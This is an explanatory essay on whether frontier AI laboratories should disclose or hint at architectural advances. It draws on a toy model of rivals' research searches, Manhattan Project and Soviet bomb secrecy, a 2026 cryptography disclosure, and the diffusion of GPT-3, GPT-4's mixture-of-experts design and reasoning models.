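# Whether frontier AI laboratories should disclose, or hint at, advances in model architecture

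## Architectural secrets and degrees of disclosure

Frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A model's architecture is the set of operations it applies to its input, in what order and how often. The large AI companies mostly published their architectures in the 2010s but now mostly keep them secret. They give a commercial reason, that a published design helps competitors, and a safety reason, that a design that makes models more capable could reach careless developers or leave a careful developer without enough time for testing.

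If the safety reason for secrecy is sound, a laboratory might have grounds to avoid hints as well as full disclosure, because knowing that an idea works may be enough to prompt a rival to look for it. A hint is a public statement or sign that reveals the existence or general area of an advance, but not the method. The issue became a public dispute in September 2026, after press reports that OpenAI's model Astra used recurrent depth, a design that passes data through the same layers several times before the model produces its next piece of text.

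### What an architecture is

Most large language models descend from the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). These models predict the next piece of text. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In the standard version of the first transformer, each list had 512 entries. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which performs two main operations.

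Attention lets every position in the text draw on other positions. Each position produces three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. The model multiplies one position's query with the keys of the others to score how relevant each of them is. It scales the scores, turns them into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. In symbols this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key. A small network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts its numbers into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

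Before it answers, a reasoning model works through the problem by writing text to itself, called a chain of thought. Each token becomes input for the next, so intermediate results carry forward, and the model runs through all its layers again to produce each new token. The architecture therefore limits how much the model can compute between one token and the next. Longer computations have to pass through text, where people can read at least some of them, so a change of architecture can matter to safety researchers as well as to competitors.

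Better performance can also come from more computing power, better data or a new training method. Vaswani and colleagues include an example of each in their experiments. They scored English-to-German translations with BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

| What changed | The comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The standard transformer against the best earlier system, a group of convolutional networks | 27.3 BLEU against 26.4, with about one twenty-third of the training computation |
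| Computing power | A wider transformer, still with six layers on each side, trained for three times as many steps | 28.4 BLEU against 27.3, with about seven times the computation |
| Training method | Training with and without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network | 25.8 BLEU with it, 24.6 without, on a development set |
| Data | Grammatical parsing learned from 40,000 sentences, then with about 17 million more | 91.3 against 92.7 on a standard parsing score |

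In practice the categories overlap, because a new architecture often needs new training settings before it works. Competitors still care a good deal about which category produced a gain, since a sentence in an interview might let them copy a model's layout but not a data centre.

### Weights, secrets and the fact of an advance

A laboratory with a new model has three different things it might protect.

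The most obvious secret is the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Whoever holds them can run the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes the architecture among the things that need protection but treats the finished weights as an attacker's most likely immediate target. The weights are at least contained in files, which a company can keep on guarded servers.

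Algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished knowledge of how to build or train a model better, are harder to guard. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) count architectures among these secrets, along with training methods, ways of preparing data and techniques for running a finished model efficiently, but not weights, raw data or computing power. The knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), it increasingly goes unpublished for commercial reasons, and its protection against theft is probably more neglected than that of weights.

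Stolen weights and stolen know-how also have different uses. Weights give a thief one working model at once, while know-how gives the thief nothing to run but can be applied to every later model, provided the thief also has the chips, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model towards answers people prefer. Anyone who had obtained it before publication could have improved every language model they later trained. According to the same report, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

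A laboratory may also disclose only that an advance exists. Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), distinguishes the risk of sharing detailed data, such as a weapon blueprint, from that of sharing a general idea, which may be enough to guide a well-prepared developer. Even a demonstration that something is possible can help an imitator. He also describes a risk from drawing attention to one promising idea among many, which helps a searcher even when the idea is already published. This last risk applies well to AI architectures, since a laboratory's secret may be that a published but half-forgotten proposal works at large scale.

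The usual example is the atomic bomb. The historian Steven Shapin writes in *Loose Talk* (2021) that Hiroshima revealed the biggest secret of the Manhattan Project, which was that such a weapon was possible. Other countries still needed the knowledge and industrial resources to build one. Proof that something is possible can be valuable even when most of the work remains, and the case for silence about AI designs depends on how much work remains after such proof.

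### Six steps of disclosure

Openness comes in degrees. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) describes it as a quantity with several dimensions, covering code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. A scale of six steps is enough to describe how much a laboratory discloses about a single advance in architecture.

Take an invented laboratory, Harrow. Its researchers have replaced some of the attention layers in their model with a small store of notes that the model updates as it reads. The model now handles very long documents at a tenth of the former cost. Harrow has these choices:

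1. Silence. Harrow uses the model internally and tells the public nothing.
2. A claim of capability. Harrow announces that its model can answer questions about a 5,000-page case file at a tenth of the old price. It does not explain how.
3. A hint at the kind of advance. Harrow's chief scientist tells an interviewer that the gain came from the architecture and that the data and chips were the same as before.
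4. The name of the technique. A Harrow engineer writes that the model uses "memory layers".
5. The main parameters. Harrow discloses that every fourth layer is a memory layer with 4,096 slots, and that the model rewrites the slots after every 512 tokens.
6. A full paper with code. Anyone with enough chips can train a small version and check the result.

Each step leaves a rival with less work. After the announcement, the rival knows that a model can read long documents efficiently. After the interview, it knows to try new layouts rather than change its data. Once it has the name, its researchers can turn to the existing literature on memory in neural networks, and knowing the parameters saves them many trial runs. Once it has the paper and code, the remaining work is mostly engineering. A hint, as defined above, is a disclosure at step 2 or 3.

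Who benefits from a disclosure also depends on how detailed it is. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) sorts the dangers of published research by the skill a misuser needs. Finished software helps people with almost no technical ability. Detailed information, including code and trained models, helps people who have some ability but lack good researchers. A small criminal group therefore could not act on a vague remark about architecture, but another frontier laboratory might gain a lot from it, so the argument over hints is mainly about strong competitors.

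The scale leaves out model weights, which Harrow could withhold even if it published its code. The audience can also vary at any point on the scale. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, points out that a laboratory can share information with safety researchers or other trusted parties without making it public. The paper also stresses that disclosure is hard to undo, whereas a laboratory that stays silent can always publish later. This gives silence an advantage when the consequences are uncertain, though delay does harm if outsiders needed the information in the meantime.

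A laboratory does not fully control how much of its architecture becomes known. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that once a model is on sale, outsiders may be able to infer part of its architecture from test results, outputs and response times. Some advances, such as the idea of a reasoning model, are obvious from use, while a subtle training trick may leave no trace. An adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may also infer that the idea is valuable, as Bostrom warned in his 2011 typology.

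### From the transformer paper to GPT-4

The 2017 transformer paper is at step 6. Vaswani and colleagues gave the number of layers, the width of each part, the number of parallel attention units and the formula for the learning rate. They named the training data, published a link to their code, and reported that the standard model took 100,000 steps, or 12 hours, to train on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Such openness was normal at the time. Bostrom observed in the same year that researchers preferred employers who let them publish, because publication built their reputations, so a company that wanted the best people had a selfish reason to be open.

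OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) described GPT-4 as a transformer-style model trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data, then further trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI withheld further details about the architecture, including the model's size, and about the hardware, amount of training computation, dataset construction and training method. It explained this decision in half a sentence, citing "the competitive landscape" and the "safety implications" of models as large as GPT-4.

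OpenAI was far more forthcoming about capability. It reported, for instance, that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam. It also showed that it could predict GPT-4's final training performance from much smaller models, but its chart gave computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers could see that the prediction worked but not how big the training run had been. The broad family of the design was therefore public, and whatever was new within it stayed at step 2.

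OpenAI did not say which dangers the missing details would create, or for whom. It did plan to give further details to additional third parties, who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency. A company that cared only about its market share would have withheld the same details, so it is hard to distinguish OpenAI's two stated reasons, competition and safety, from outside. That OpenAI withheld the details is therefore no evidence that the safety reason is correct, and that reason needs a separate argument.

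### The safety argument for withholding

The argument has four premises:

1. Hints speed up rivals.
2. Faster rivals raise the risk of serious harm.
3. The leading laboratory puts its lead to good use.
4. The laboratory can keep the secret.

All four conditions have to hold, at least roughly, for silence to make anyone safer. Even then, the benefit has to be weighed against what outsiders lose. Wasil and colleagues, who favour more caution in publishing, accept that openness lets external researchers find flaws. Bostrom likewise thought in 2017 that it was desirable for outsiders to be able to contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans.

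The claim that hints speed up rivals is most plausible for rivals with strong research teams and spare computing power, who lack only a reason to choose one direction over another. The claim is weaker when a lab discloses less. A full paper with code obviously helps a competitor, but a remark that "the architecture changed" may reveal little that the product had not already shown. An argument against publishing the paper therefore doesn't by itself justify withholding the remark, though people often conflate the two.

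The claim about risk depends on racing between laboratories. Wasil and colleagues imagine twenty major laboratories, all within three months of the leader. In that scenario, the least cautious laboratory is more likely to reach a dangerous system first, and the cautious ones feel pressure to cut their testing to keep up. Bostrom warned that openness about science and code could tighten the competition until no laboratory can win while using a safety method that slows its work or reduces performance. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, however, call it highly contested whether the spread of general improvements in AI is a net harm or benefit to society. Someone who fears one company's dominance more than a race will reject the premise.

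A lead gives a laboratory extra months, which it could spend on testing and safeguards or on building the next, more dangerous model sooner. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that their case relies on the leading laboratories being relatively responsible, and that otherwise a concentration of power in a few firms could be undesirable. A hint from a reckless leader might even do some good by letting a more careful laboratory catch up.

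Keeping an architecture secret takes much more than not publishing it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty experts and identified 44 routes by which algorithmic knowledge can escape, many of them through people rather than computers. Participants in their workshop thought that an idea as compact as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Protection against the most capable states might require isolated buildings and limits on researchers' travel, which few scientists would welcome. Rivals can also discover ideas independently, so some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, though others may give one for years. If a well-funded rival has already learned the design from a former employee, public silence does not slow that rival, but it still keeps the design from outside researchers who might have found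 a flaw.

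## How a hint shortens a competitor's search

The claim that hints speed up rivals is based on a view of research as a search. A team that wants a better model has more ideas that might work than it has computing power to try at once, and no guarantee that any will succeed, so a pointer to one promising idea can help a great deal, as Bostrom warned in *Information Hazards*.

A hint can persuade a rival to start searching, because the rival now knows there is something to find, and to continue after repeated failures. It can also rule out some ideas. Finally, it can help the rival's researchers get money and staff, since a manager who would not fund a guess may fund an effort to catch up with an existing product.

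A hint can have one of these effects without the other. When Harrow, the invented laboratory with the cheap long-document model, announces its new price, competitors learn that such a model is possible, but their lists get no shorter. If Harrow instead advertised for specialists in memory layers before it had a working model, competitors could shorten their lists but still wouldn't know whether memory layers work.

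### Twenty ideas, one of which works

As a toy model, suppose a rival of Harrow has listed 20 ideas for handling long documents with little compute. Exactly one works, each is equally likely to be it, and each takes a month to test. If the rival tests one idea at a time, the right one is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence, so the search takes (1 + 20)/2 = 10.5 months on average.

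Now Harrow's chief scientist tells an interviewer that the gain came from the architecture. If four of the 20 ideas are changes of architecture, the rival can drop the other 16, and its average search time falls to (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 months. When a Harrow engineer then names memory layers, the rival needs only one month to test that idea. The interview saved the rival eight months on average, while the engineer's more specific remark saved only another month and a half.

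A richer rival that can run five tests at once gets through the 20 ideas in four batches. The right idea is equally likely to be in any batch, so the search takes an average of (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5 months. After the interview, the rival tests the four remaining ideas together and finishes in one month. The hint saves it 1.5 months, compared with eight months for the poorer rival. Learning the name would then save it the cost of three tests but no more time.

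In this model, hints help poorer rivals most, provided they can afford to run the tests, because a rich laboratory can make up for ignorance with computing power. A hint therefore tends to narrow the gaps among these competitors. The laboratory just behind the leader gains a few weeks, while those further back gain most of a year, which moves the field closer to the crowded race that Wasil and colleagues fear.

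### Proof that the thing can be done

So far the rival has known that one of its ideas works. Before Harrow's announcement it did not know that. Suppose there is a 30% chance that one of the 20 works and a 70% chance that none does, and that each test costs one unit of money. If one works, the rival pays for 10.5 tests on average. If none does, it pays for all 20. The expected cost is

0.3 × 10.5 + 0.7 × 20 = 17.15 units.

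Before the announcement, the rival has a 30% chance of success, so the search breaks even when success is worth 17.15/0.3, or about 57 units. After the announcement, success is certain and the expected cost is 10.5 units, so a reward of 10.5 is enough. The announcement therefore makes the search worthwhile for every rival that values success at between 10.5 and 57 units, even though Harrow has not ruled out any ideas.

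| What the rival knows | Average search, one test at a time | Average search, five at once | Reward needed to break even, one test at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a 30% chance that one of 20 ideas works | 10.5 months, if one does | 2.5 months, if one does | about 57 units |
| One of the 20 works | 10.5 months | 2.5 months | 10.5 units |
| One of a particular four works | 2.5 months | 1 month | 2.5 units |
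| Which idea works | 1 month | 1 month | 1 unit |

Suppose instead that Harrow's early job advertisement points to four ideas but leaves the chance that any of them works at 30%. The expected cost is then 0.3 × 2.5 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.55 units, and the break-even reward is about 12. With these numbers, knowing which ideas to try lowers the break-even reward nearly as much as knowing that a working idea exists.

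Proof also matters to a rival that has already started. After ten failed tests, the chance that any of the ideas works has dropped from 30% to about 18%. A rival that was right to start should still carry on, because only ten tests remain and the break-even reward has fallen slightly, to about 52 units. But a team leader who asks for ten more months of computing time at those odds may well lose it to a colleague with a safer project. If Harrow makes its announcement at that point, the team leader can say that one of the ten remaining ideas works and will take 5.5 months to find on average.

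The model assumes a good deal:

- The right idea, if there is one, is on the rival's list, and the rival has no favourites.
- Every test takes the same time, costs the same and gives the right answer.
- A failed test says nothing about which of the other ideas is better.
- Nobody else publishes the answer in the meantime.
- The rival believes the hint and reads it correctly.
- The clock stops at the first successful test, before the work of training a full-sized model.

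Real researchers try their favourite ideas first, so a hint saves them little time if the right idea is already near the top of their list. Unreliable tests make a hint more useful. A good idea can fail because somebody chose a bad training setting, and a rival that knows success is possible has reason to try again. A hint also helps a rival that might misread it. A rival with only an even chance of picking the right four ideas takes 2.5 months when it picks correctly and 12.5 when it does not. The average is 7.5 months, three months less than with no hint.

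The most doubtful assumption is that the right idea is on the list. If it isn't, knowing that the advance is possible may lead the rival to try all 20 ideas without success before it looks for another.

### Obvious routes and clever tricks

Commenters on the forum LessWrong argued over this point in 2023, under *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), a post about the company's strategy. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude in 2022 and released it once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. One commenter gave Anthropic credit for this and ranked a developer's options by how much each speeds up the field, from least to most:

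1. Build nothing.
2. Build something and keep it completely secret.
3. Build something that competitors learn about.
4. Build something and create public excitement with demonstrations.
5. Build something, create the excitement and release it to customers.

Options 3 and 4 both give competitors proof of possibility, so they would look the same in the search model. The commenter was right to separate them, because a public demonstration also reaches investors and job applicants, which raises the reward for success as well as the odds of success. Another participant accepted the ranking but added that an option can be very bad even when worse ones exist.

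Even option 3 may be enough to start a race. One commenter, habryka, guessed that OpenAI built ChatGPT in substantial part because someone had seen or heard about an impressive demonstration of Claude. He gave this a probability of only about 30% and offered no direct evidence, so his guess is best treated as an example of how a private demonstration could matter.

One commenter in the thread distinguished between two kinds of result. Many tasks have an obvious approach, so a competitor that learns of a success can reproduce it without further information, as may have happened with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Other results depend on a clever trick, which news of the model's performance does not reveal, though it might prompt hundreds of capable people to look for it. The commenter suspected that knowing a result has been achieved is usually most of what a competitor needs, but acknowledged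 that this might be true only of transformer models.

If an advance came by an obvious route, that route is already near the top of every competitor's list of 20 ideas, and proof that the advance is possible gives away nearly everything. If it came from a clever trick that isn't on the list, a laboratory has more to lose from a remark about the kind of advance, because the remark may add the missing idea. A biosecurity argument summarised by Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with humanity's long-term future, supports this. The argument is that seeing how something could work in principle can be harder than all the steps from there to practice, in which case the general idea carries most of the danger.

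Research that nobody meant as a hint can also add ideas to the list. Another commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* pointed to Hyena, a Stanford architecture designed to handle longer texts than a transformer could, with much less computation in training. Its designers credited interpretability research, the study of how models work internally, and cited several results from Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits* papers. Anthropic regards such work as safety research. An Anthropic employee replied that the company does not treat any area as automatically safe to publish and weighs each release individually, with a formal review for difficult cases. He declined to discuss in detail what the company considers safe, because he thought doing so would be irresponsible.

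### Szilard's campaign against publishing on fission

In nuclear physics, scientists once tried to stop rivals from starting a search. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, about five years before the discovery of fission. The historian Spencer Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) how Szilard patented his ideas, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and suggested in 1935 that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

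Fission made the danger real, because a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, and if the split releases enough new neutrons, they can split further nuclei. In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was among the few that could test whether it does. As Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, he proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission did release neutrons. Two days later Enrico Fermi, who worked at the same university as Szilard, also wrote to Joliot. Fermi said he was studying fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, and did not mention secrecy. The French now knew they had competition, and in March they published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

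Szilard kept trying. The group at Columbia University had made the same discovery and agreed to delay its papers, and his friends won the support of prominent physicists in Britain and the United States. Under their plan, authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would wait to print them. Joliot's group refused because they disliked secrecy in principle, doubted that everyone would comply, and worried about losing money for nuclear energy research if others published first. They also cited an American press report that gave the false impression that the secret was already out.

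On 22 April 1939 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government and start experimenting with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French results set off official research programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

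The paper contained a measurement, so it was more than a hint, but no one could have built a bomb from it. Although the measured value was wrong, the paper gave scientists a reason to begin and something to show the officials who controlled the money.

Other results stayed secret, including a measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs. A reactor needs a material, called a moderator, to slow its neutrons without absorbing many of them. In 1940 Fermi and his colleague Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but a senior colleague at Columbia eventually persuaded him to keep it secret. German scientists measured carbon later that year and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing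 the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

The German error violates the search model's assumption that tests give the right answer, and it made the secret much more valuable. The German physicists had already ruled out carbon. A statement that someone had a working carbon reactor, even without figures, might have been enough to make them check their measurement. An AI laboratory that abandoned a design after a flawed experiment could benefit from a hint in the same way.

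### Details, proof and the Soviet bomb

The Soviet case allows a rough comparison between detailed secrets and plain proof, because Stalin's government had some of the details years before the proof. *David Holloway's Interview* (Nuclear Museum, 2018), with a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes what happened to the MAUD report, a secret British study that concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. A Soviet agent got the report to Moscow that October, but for some time nobody acted on it. The German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the intelligence services, suspected a trap.

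Stalin approved a small atomic project in September 1942. As late as May 1945, Beria and the project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, were asking for only about 400 more people for the main laboratory. After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme. By 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, around half of them mining or prospecting for uranium.

The Soviet Union had therefore made a modest effort after receiving a detailed and accurate report, and an enormous one after a public demonstration. Part of the reason is that a stolen report may be disinformation, whereas nobody could have faked the bombing of Hiroshima. But the effort also grew because the end of the war freed people and factories, and because Stalin feared that the United States would use its monopoly to impose a postwar settlement. Similarly, when a competitor releases a much better model, AI companies learn both that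 such a model is possible and that they will lose customers if they can't match it.

Within a week of the Hiroshima bombing, the American government released an official account of the bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), known as the Smyth Report. Half a century later, Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the British bomb study, wrote in The New York Review of Books that Soviet scientists had the advantage of knowing that the bomb would work. He added that secret and public information, including the Smyth Report, helped them choose among the possible approaches.

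The Soviets also had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, though they checked all of it themselves in case it was unreliable. With this help, they tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after their crash programme began, which is about as long as the Manhattan Project had taken. Peierls considered the result impressive for a country that the war had devastated, but it also shows how much work can remain once the search is over. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where its uranium would come from. Kurchatov estimated that 100 tons of uranium oxide found in Germany saved a year on the first reactor. A laboratory that learns a rival's architecture but lacks the chips to train a large model has a similar problem.

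Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have developed a bomb without the spies, though more slowly. Two of them had already used a method from a published paper by Peierls to calculate that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of explosive material. Peierls had wondered whether he ought to publish the paper.

### When silence is a hint

Secrecy can give a rival information too. In January 1939 a secretary at Columbia opened a telegram by mistake, and Szilard learned that it described Joliot's experiments as secret. He had little doubt that they involved fission. The French were working on fission, but Szilard was right partly by luck. Weart points out that Joliot had only just started, and that it is unclear what the telegram was about.

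The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov drew a similar conclusion from less evidence. He noticed that American journals had stopped carrying new papers on nuclear physics, inferred that the United States had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one. In The New York Review of Books, Peierls doubted that the letter alone would have made a difference, since intelligence reports were reaching Stalin by other routes. The episode is good evidence that missing papers can reveal a programme, but it only weakly supports the claim that they speed up a rival.

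Flyorov could draw a conclusion from the absence of American fission papers because it was new. American physicists had published freely on fission until 1940, when they set up a voluntary committee to review sensitive papers. The committee covered every field of possible military interest, and Smyth calls it very successful at preventing publication. Large AI companies now withhold most details of most models, so one more omission reveals less than it would have in 2017.

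Selective denials are a bigger risk. Suppose outsiders give a 20% chance to the rumour that Harrow uses memory layers, and Harrow's press office denies nine out of ten false rumours but declines to comment on true ones. Out of 100 such rumours, the office would decline to comment on all 20 true ones and eight of the 80 false ones. A reporter who hears "no comment" can therefore raise the estimate from 20% to 20 out of 28, or 71%. If Harrow declines to comment on every rumour, the chance stays at 20%.

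This is why consistently refusing to confirm or deny protects a secret better than staying silent only on the sensitive points. Under this policy, Harrow must let false rumours stand, and it will most want to make an exception when a rumour makes its model sound dangerous. It must also adopt the policy before it has anything to hide. Nonlinear considers a related strategy, in which an organisation is generally quick to censor. Each refusal may attract attention at first, but outsiders could gradually lose interest in what the organisation withholds. The strategy could also backfire, and evidence is hard to find because people mostly hear about the attempts at suppression that failed.

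A laboratory can give away information through public warnings, just as it can through selective silence. Bostrom gives the example of defence planners who, by concentrating on viral attacks, show an adversary that viruses are a promising weapon. A laboratory that publicly worries about the risks of a particular architecture may likewise reveal to competitors that it has seen that architecture work.

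### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The discoveries could help attackers, and the companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries.

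An attacker still learns a good deal from the announcement. It proves that such weaknesses exist and that current AI models can help find them, and two separate discoveries suggest that the search is not hopelessly long. Because the announcement places the flaws in the underlying mathematics, an attacker need not look for programming mistakes. It also rules out the post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers, and any connection to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, a branch of mathematics used in some of those methods. These details narrow the search, but many candidates remain. Withholding the dates also makes sense, since they could help a rival estimate which generation of models was needed and how long the work took.

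Anthropic had published earlier findings in detail. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use at the time. When a company publishes its harmless attacks in detail but withholds the next one, readers can infer that the new attack is more serious. That inference added little in December, because the statement itself said that the weaknesses affected cryptography protecting the internet.

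The companies gave the hint despite the risk because defenders needed time. They supported the government's call for a faster move to the post-quantum standards and brought forward their own switch, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. They also tried to make the search harder for attackers by adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

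Officials may have wanted the research itself to stop. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026), an AFP story, cites a New York Times report that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend the research. In their statement, the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

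The case for hinting was unusually strong here because defenders could act on very little information. An engineer can replace an old encryption method without knowing what is wrong with it. Outsiders who hear that a competitor has a new architecture have nothing similar to fix, so a laboratory that hints at its design needs some other benefit to weigh against the months the hint may save a rival.

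## How quickly rivals have copied disclosed and leaked techniques

Three OpenAI models show how long copying has taken. OpenAI published the design of GPT-3 in 2020. It kept GPT-4's design secret in 2023, but outsiders soon reported parts of it. In 2024 it only outlined the method behind o1, its first reasoning model. Rivals caught up each time, though OpenAI's disclosures were never their only help.

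### GPT-3 and its imitators

In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters, or weights. It showed that a familiar architecture became far more capable when trained with much more computing power. OpenAI published the architecture and training settings but kept the weights private, and soon let outsiders use the model through an online interface.

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) examines how similar models spread. He wrote case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, using public sources and exchanges with about 30 experts. He called a model GPT-3-like if it predicted text, used all its parameters for every token and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. A replication also had to use the same architecture and score within 2% of the original on the same tests. Cottier warns that many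 of his figures are uncertain by a factor of ten, and that he generalised from a few cases in one narrow field.

| Model | Developer | Months after GPT-3's publication | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | 7 | First model to outperform GPT-3 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | 12 | First GPT-3-like model that a rival made public |
| PaLM | Google | about 18 | Google's first model to surpass GPT-3 |
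| OPT-175B | Meta | 23 | First successful deliberate replication |

DeepMind had Gopher by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper came out, but did not publish a paper on it until December 2021. An outsider would therefore have put the lag at 19 months.

Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, thinks publicity about GPT-3's abilities did most to speed up its imitators, followed by donated computing power and free software for training large models. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, but had not yet seen how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. Cottier also attributes the excitement more to demonstrations than to the GPT-3 paper, and says it rose sharply once people began posting examples of the model's output on Twitter.

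Cottier estimated how far GPT-3 had run ahead of expectations by combining three figures. The average trend in training computation pointed to a model of this size 25 months later. The upper edge of the trend pointed to a date only two months later, and one researcher's offhand remark suggested a year. He gave these weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months.

Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up work on large language models at Google and DeepMind by six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. This average is not very firm because its inputs are so far apart.

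The published details seem to have saved less time. Rethink Priorities estimates that a full list of training settings saves about 8% of the computing power needed for a replication. The list saved EleutherAI, an independent research group, about a month. The lack of free training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by only two weeks. Knowing that a bigger model was worth building therefore probably helped a rich competitor more than the instructions did, which is consistent with the search model in the previous section. But Cottier could not separate the effects of the paper, the publicity and inside knowledge. The case also doesn't show what effect an announcement alone would have had, because OpenAI published the details as well.

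Computing power was the main obstacle for everyone else, and expertise came second. Cottier puts the total computing cost at about $49 million for GPT-3, including trial runs, and about $6 million for OPT-175B two years later. Much of the saving came from newer chips. The cloud company CoreWeave gave EleutherAI free computing time, but not enough to match GPT-3. OpenAI had also kept its training software private, so Nvidia's engineers had to spend time writing their own. Meta and others then used Nvidia's free software, Megatron-LM.

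### The leaked design of GPT-4

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same small network in each layer. A mixture of experts replaces that network with several, called experts, and adds a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The model can store a great deal while using only some of its parameters on each token, which makes it cheaper to run.

Google researchers led by Noam Shazeer published a large mixture-of-experts model in January 2017, a few months before the transformer paper. In January 2021, Google published the Switch Transformer, which applied the technique to transformers with more than a trillion parameters. In December 2021 it introduced GLaM, a mixture of experts that outperformed GPT-3 on average across a range of tests and took about a third as much energy to train. All three papers were available to anyone planning a large model in 2022.

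When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not say whether the model used a mixture-of-experts design. That June, the programmer George Hotz said on a podcast that GPT-4 consisted of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each. In July, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that it had 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, with two in use at a time. OpenAI confirmed neither account, but both described a mixture-of-experts design.

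In December 2023, less than six months after Hotz's remark, the French company Mistral released the weights of Mixtral 8x7B. It had eight experts in each layer and used two per token, so only about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters were active at once. Databricks and xAI released the weights of larger mixture-of-experts models in March 2024. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, Mixtral helped open models advance towards GPT-4's level, but OpenAI's newer models then pulled ahead. In December 2024 DeepSeek's V3, also a mixture of experts, came within about 1.5 points of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a composite score out of 100.

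The dates suggest that the leak prompted widespread copying, but Mistral, at least, did not need it, because its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had co-written a DeepMind paper on how mixtures of experts improve with size, published in February 2022. Meta had known of the rumours for a year when it released Llama 3.1, its large open model, in July 2024, but it used an ordinary dense design, explaining that this made training more stable.

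The leak could still have mattered to a team that knew the literature but doubted it. Published papers showed that the design worked at Google, while the leak suggested that the best model at the time depended on it. This is the risk Bostrom describes of drawing attention to an idea that is already published. Mixtures of experts have since become common among leading open models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 of them for each request, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model* (2026).

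### Reasoning models before o1

In the third case, OpenAI has since disclosed roughly when it had its first internal result. Its chief scientist recalls in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that a research project called RLSlow convinced the company in mid-2023 that it could scale up the training of reasoning models.

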